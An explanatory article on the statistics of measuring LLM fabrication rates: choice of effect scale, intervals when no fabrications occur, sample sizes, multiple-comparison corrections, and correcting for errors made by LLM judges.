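NIST, the US standards institute, recommends a similar approach in its *New Report* (2026), which applies such regressions to 22 models on three benchmarks. The regressions often gave more precise estimates than simple averages, but they rely on more assumptions. The report also separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly on the first measure but not on the second. A tester who wants to know how a system will handle next year's parts needs the second measure.

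### How the scale changes the answer

Suppose grounding lowers model A's fabrication rate from 40% to 20% and model B's from 4% to 2%. Whether the effect differs between the models depends on how the tester measures it.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in percentage points | 20 | 2 |
| Rate with grounding / rate without | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Odds with grounding / odds without | 0.375 | 0.49 |

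Grounding halves the fabrication rate of both models, so it helps them equally when measured as a ratio of rates, but it helps model A ten times as much as the other when measured in percentage points. The odds ratio used by logistic regression shows a modest difference. With enough data, a test could find a significant interaction between grounding and model in percentage points or odds, but none in the ratio of rates.

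Percentage points are useful for deciding whether to deploy an approach, because costs and harm depend on the number of fabrications. In 10,000 requests, grounding prevents 2,000 fabrications by model A but only 200 by model B, so it may be worth paying for only with A. The ratio of rates is useful for judging how well the approach works relative to the number of errors a model makes without it. The ratio can also give a rough prediction for a workload with a different starting rate, if the tester has reason to think it will hold.

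However, the comparison of ratios depends on whether the tester counts replies with or without fabrications. If the tester counts those without, model A goes from 60% to 80% and model B from 96% to 98%, so the ratios are no longer equal (1.33 and 1.02). Odds ratios avoid this inconsistency, but few readers can interpret them. It is therefore better to fit the regression using odds and then report the rates it predicts for each model and arm.

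*Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* distinguishes effects that differ only in size from those where a treatment helps one group but is useless or harmful in another. If an approach lowers one model's fabrication rate and raises another's, the effects differ on every scale in the table. A reversal is therefore stronger evidence of a real difference between models than a difference in size alone, provided chance can't explain either change. Effects in the same direction may differ on one scale but not another, so the tester should choose the main scale before seeing the results.

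### What zero fabrications prove

Wilson's method gives a more careful limit than the 3/*n* rule of thumb. If a model fabricates nothing in *n* independent trials, the 95% interval for its true rate ends at

upper limit = 1.96² / (n + 1.96²)

In the PEN-STACK tests, two models that were told not to fabricate invented 0 of 240 quantities. The upper limit of Wilson's 95% interval for that rate is 3.84 / 243.84, or about 1.6%, which Mahaboob Ali and colleagues also report. The 3/*n* rule gives 1.25% because it allows a 5% chance of error on one side, while Wilson's interval allows about 2.5% on each side.

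Even the 1.6% limit is probably too low, because the 240 quantities came from only 40 tasks and may not be independent. In the extreme case, where each task counts as one independent trial, the limit would be 8.8%. To show that a rate is below 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,800 independent trials without a fabrication.

Finding no fabrications in one arm also doesn't prove that it is better than another. The smallest PEN-STACK model fabricated 5 of 240 quantities with the instruction and none with tools. Even if all the quantities were independent, a difference this large would occur about 6% of the time by chance.

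If a model never fabricates in one arm, its odds of fabrication there are zero and their logarithm is minus infinity, so an ordinary logistic regression cannot give a usable estimate. A Bayesian regression with mild assumptions about plausible effect sizes can give one, but the estimate depends partly on those assumptions, so the tester should still report the raw counts.

### How many items a test needs

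A test that is large enough to show that retrieval works on average is often too small to show that its effect differs between models. Let v be the variance (the squared standard error) of the measured effect in each of two models. If the two errors are independent, then

variance of the average effect = (v + v) / 4 = v/2

variance of the difference = v + v = 2v

The variance of the difference in effect between models is four times that of the average effect. Since variance is inversely proportional to the number of items, detecting a difference as large as the average effect takes four times as many items as detecting the average effect itself. Detecting a difference half that size takes 16 times as many.

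In the example, the average effect is 6.3 points. A test needs about 200 items for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, and about 800 for the same chance of detecting a 6.3-point difference in effect between the models. Detecting the observed difference of 4 points would require about 2,000 items.

Using the same items for every model can reduce these numbers. If retrieval tends to help both models on the same items, part of the chance variation cancels out when the tester subtracts one effect from the other. With a correlation of 0.3 between the item scores, the factor of four falls to about two. The tester can estimate this correlation with a pilot test. Running each item several times also helps if the model's answers vary, but it can't make up for having too few items.

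### How many models a test needs

Showing that an approach works for models in general requires testing more models, not just more items. Suppose retrieval clearly reduces fabrication in all six models tested. Wilson's formula with zero failures in six trials gives an upper limit of 39%, so retrieval could still fail to help more than a third of all models. With three models, the limit is 56%. Both limits assume that the models are a random sample, but in practice several may come from the same company and share much of their training. Mahaboob Ali and colleagues say that three model families are too few to predict which models will obey an instruction not to fabricate.

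The same problem affects explanations based on a model's size or type. If the three largest of six models gain most from retrieval, the reason may be their size, their age, their training or chance.

Mulakkayala and colleagues show that comparing only one detector of each size can be misleading. They trained hallucination detectors from language models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, five times for each size. One run at each size produced no usable results. In the other four, the larger detectors scored 3.9 points higher on average, but the interval for that difference ran from −5.5 to 13.4 points. The best larger detector scored 79.6, which alone might have suggested that size was an advantage.

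### Many comparisons at once

The more comparisons a tester makes, the more likely at least one is to look significant by chance. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally accurate models and tested all six pairs. At least one pair appeared to differ in 19% of the simulations, although each test had only a 5% error rate. Six models form 15 pairs, so comparing the effects of five approaches in each pair takes 75 tests. If no effects differed, about four of those tests would still be significant on average.

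Holm's method corrects for running many tests. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With 15 tests, the smallest must be below 0.05/15, the next below 0.05/14, and so on. The first p-value to miss its threshold counts as non-significant, as do all those after it. In Mandujano Reyes's test of six real models, five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before this correction and three after it.

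The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, so it suits a first search for differences that a later test will check. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, can apply either method to every pair of models, including pairs the user may not plan to report.

Running fewer tests is simpler. The tester can name a few main comparisons in advance; Mulakkayala and colleagues named five. For each approach, the tester can then run one overall interaction test to see whether the approach's effect varies between models before looking at individual pairs.

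### Correcting for the judge's errors

None of these methods corrects for a judge model that labels replies wrongly. When Mulakkayala and colleagues measured how much rewriting faulty answers helped, the result depended on the judge. The interval for the reduction in unsupported content ran from 25.2 to 31.6 points with Qwen as the judge and from 0.6 to 2.5 with Gemma. Both intervals are narrow because they cover only the chance variation between answers, not the judges' errors.

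If people label a sample of replies, the tester can estimate two properties of the judge. Sensitivity is the share of real fabrications that it flags, and specificity is the share of clean replies that it passes. The judge flags some replies correctly and others by mistake:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which researchers first used for medical screening:

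true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Take a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. If it flags 10% of replies without retrieval and 6% with it, the corrected rates are

(0.10 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 5.9% and (0.06 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 1.2%

Retrieval appears to remove 40% of fabrications in the raw figures but 80% in the corrected ones. Most of the flags were false alarms, because this judge would flag 5% of replies even if none contained a fabrication.

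*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. This judge overstates rates below 33% and understates those above it, which can create a false interaction between grounding and model. If grounding halves the two models' true fabrication rates, from 40% to 20% for model A and from 4% to 2% for model B, the judge would report a fall from 39% to 22% for A and from 8.4% to 6.7% for B. Grounding would seem to remove 44% of A's fabrications but only 20% of B's, even though the judge is equally accurate for both.

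The accuracy of the correction depends on the labels used to calculate it. When fabrications are rare, specificity matters most. If the true specificity in the retrieval example were 0.94 instead of 0.95, the corrected rate with retrieval would be zero instead of 1.2%. An estimate of 0.95 from 200 clean replies has a margin of error of about 3 points, so 200 replies are too few to tell the two values apart. In one of the examples by Lee and colleagues, about 200 labelled replies gave an interval less than 10 points wide, which may be adequate for a rate near 30% but not for one near 1%.

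The final interval should include the uncertainty in the judge's accuracy as well as in the test results. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), for example, GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments from different reviewers were similar. Measured against 164 pairs labelled by people, it had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. The researchers then recalculated the corrected rate 10,000 times, varying both the sample of papers and the judge's estimated accuracy each time.

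### When the judge errs more in one arm

If the judge is equally accurate in both arms, its errors shrink the difference in percentage points but don't reverse it. With the judge above, a true difference of 4.7 points appears as 4. Unequal errors can reverse the difference. Suppose retrieval lowers the true fabrication rate from 8% to 5%, but the longer answers cause more false alarms, so specificity falls from 0.95 to 0.90. The measured rate would be 11.8% without retrieval and 14% with it, so retrieval would appear to increase fabrication.

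Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, calculates a similar reversal for a judge of answer quality. If the judge's sensitivity is 3 points lower in one arm, a real improvement of 2 points looks like a loss of 0.25 points. A larger test narrows the uncertainty around this estimate but does not correct the bias.

Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, found signs of this problem in a test of behaviour close to fabrication. Six models answered questions about 180 invented cities, films and scientists under six prompt conditions, some of which pressed the model to treat the invented subjects as real. An automatic scorer looked for unsupported claims, and a separate language model checked a sample of its labels. The scorer did well overall, with an F1 of 0.916, but its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across conditions. Each rate comes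 from only 20 to 38 clean replies, so chance could explain the spread.

A second check provides stronger evidence. Crayton compared a neutral prompt with one that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge, using 300 matched cases. The scorer measured a 9.3-point increase in unsupported claims with the confident prompt, while the checking model measured a 2.3-point increase that could have been zero. The difference between the two estimates was 7 points (interval 1.3 to 12.8). No person labelled the replies, so the results don't show which automatic method was right, although a second checking model also measured an increase of 2.3 points.

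A separate correction for each arm can remove this bias in principle, but it needs many labels. Crayton tried it on another pair of prompts with 48 labelled replies per arm, and the resulting interval ran from −15 to 20 points. It is usually better to label replies to the same items in both arms and compare the labels directly.

A judge can also be less accurate for one model than for another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but Mistral Large, acting as judge, scored Gemma 12.7 points lower. Applying the same correction to both models increased the apparent gap to 33 points, still in Qwen's favour.

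The correction failed because it divides by the judge's sensitivity + specificity − 1, which was about 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, barely better than chance. Another method, PPI++, starts from the human labels for each model and uses the judge only to adjust them. It put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true difference.

To compare an arm's effect between two models, the tester therefore needs labels for both models in both arms. According to Fiedler's checklist, the tester should report whether the scores are corrected, whether the models share a correction, and which sources of chance variation the intervals cover. The tester should also report the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model. If these are low or differ widely, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of choosing the correction with the most favourable result.
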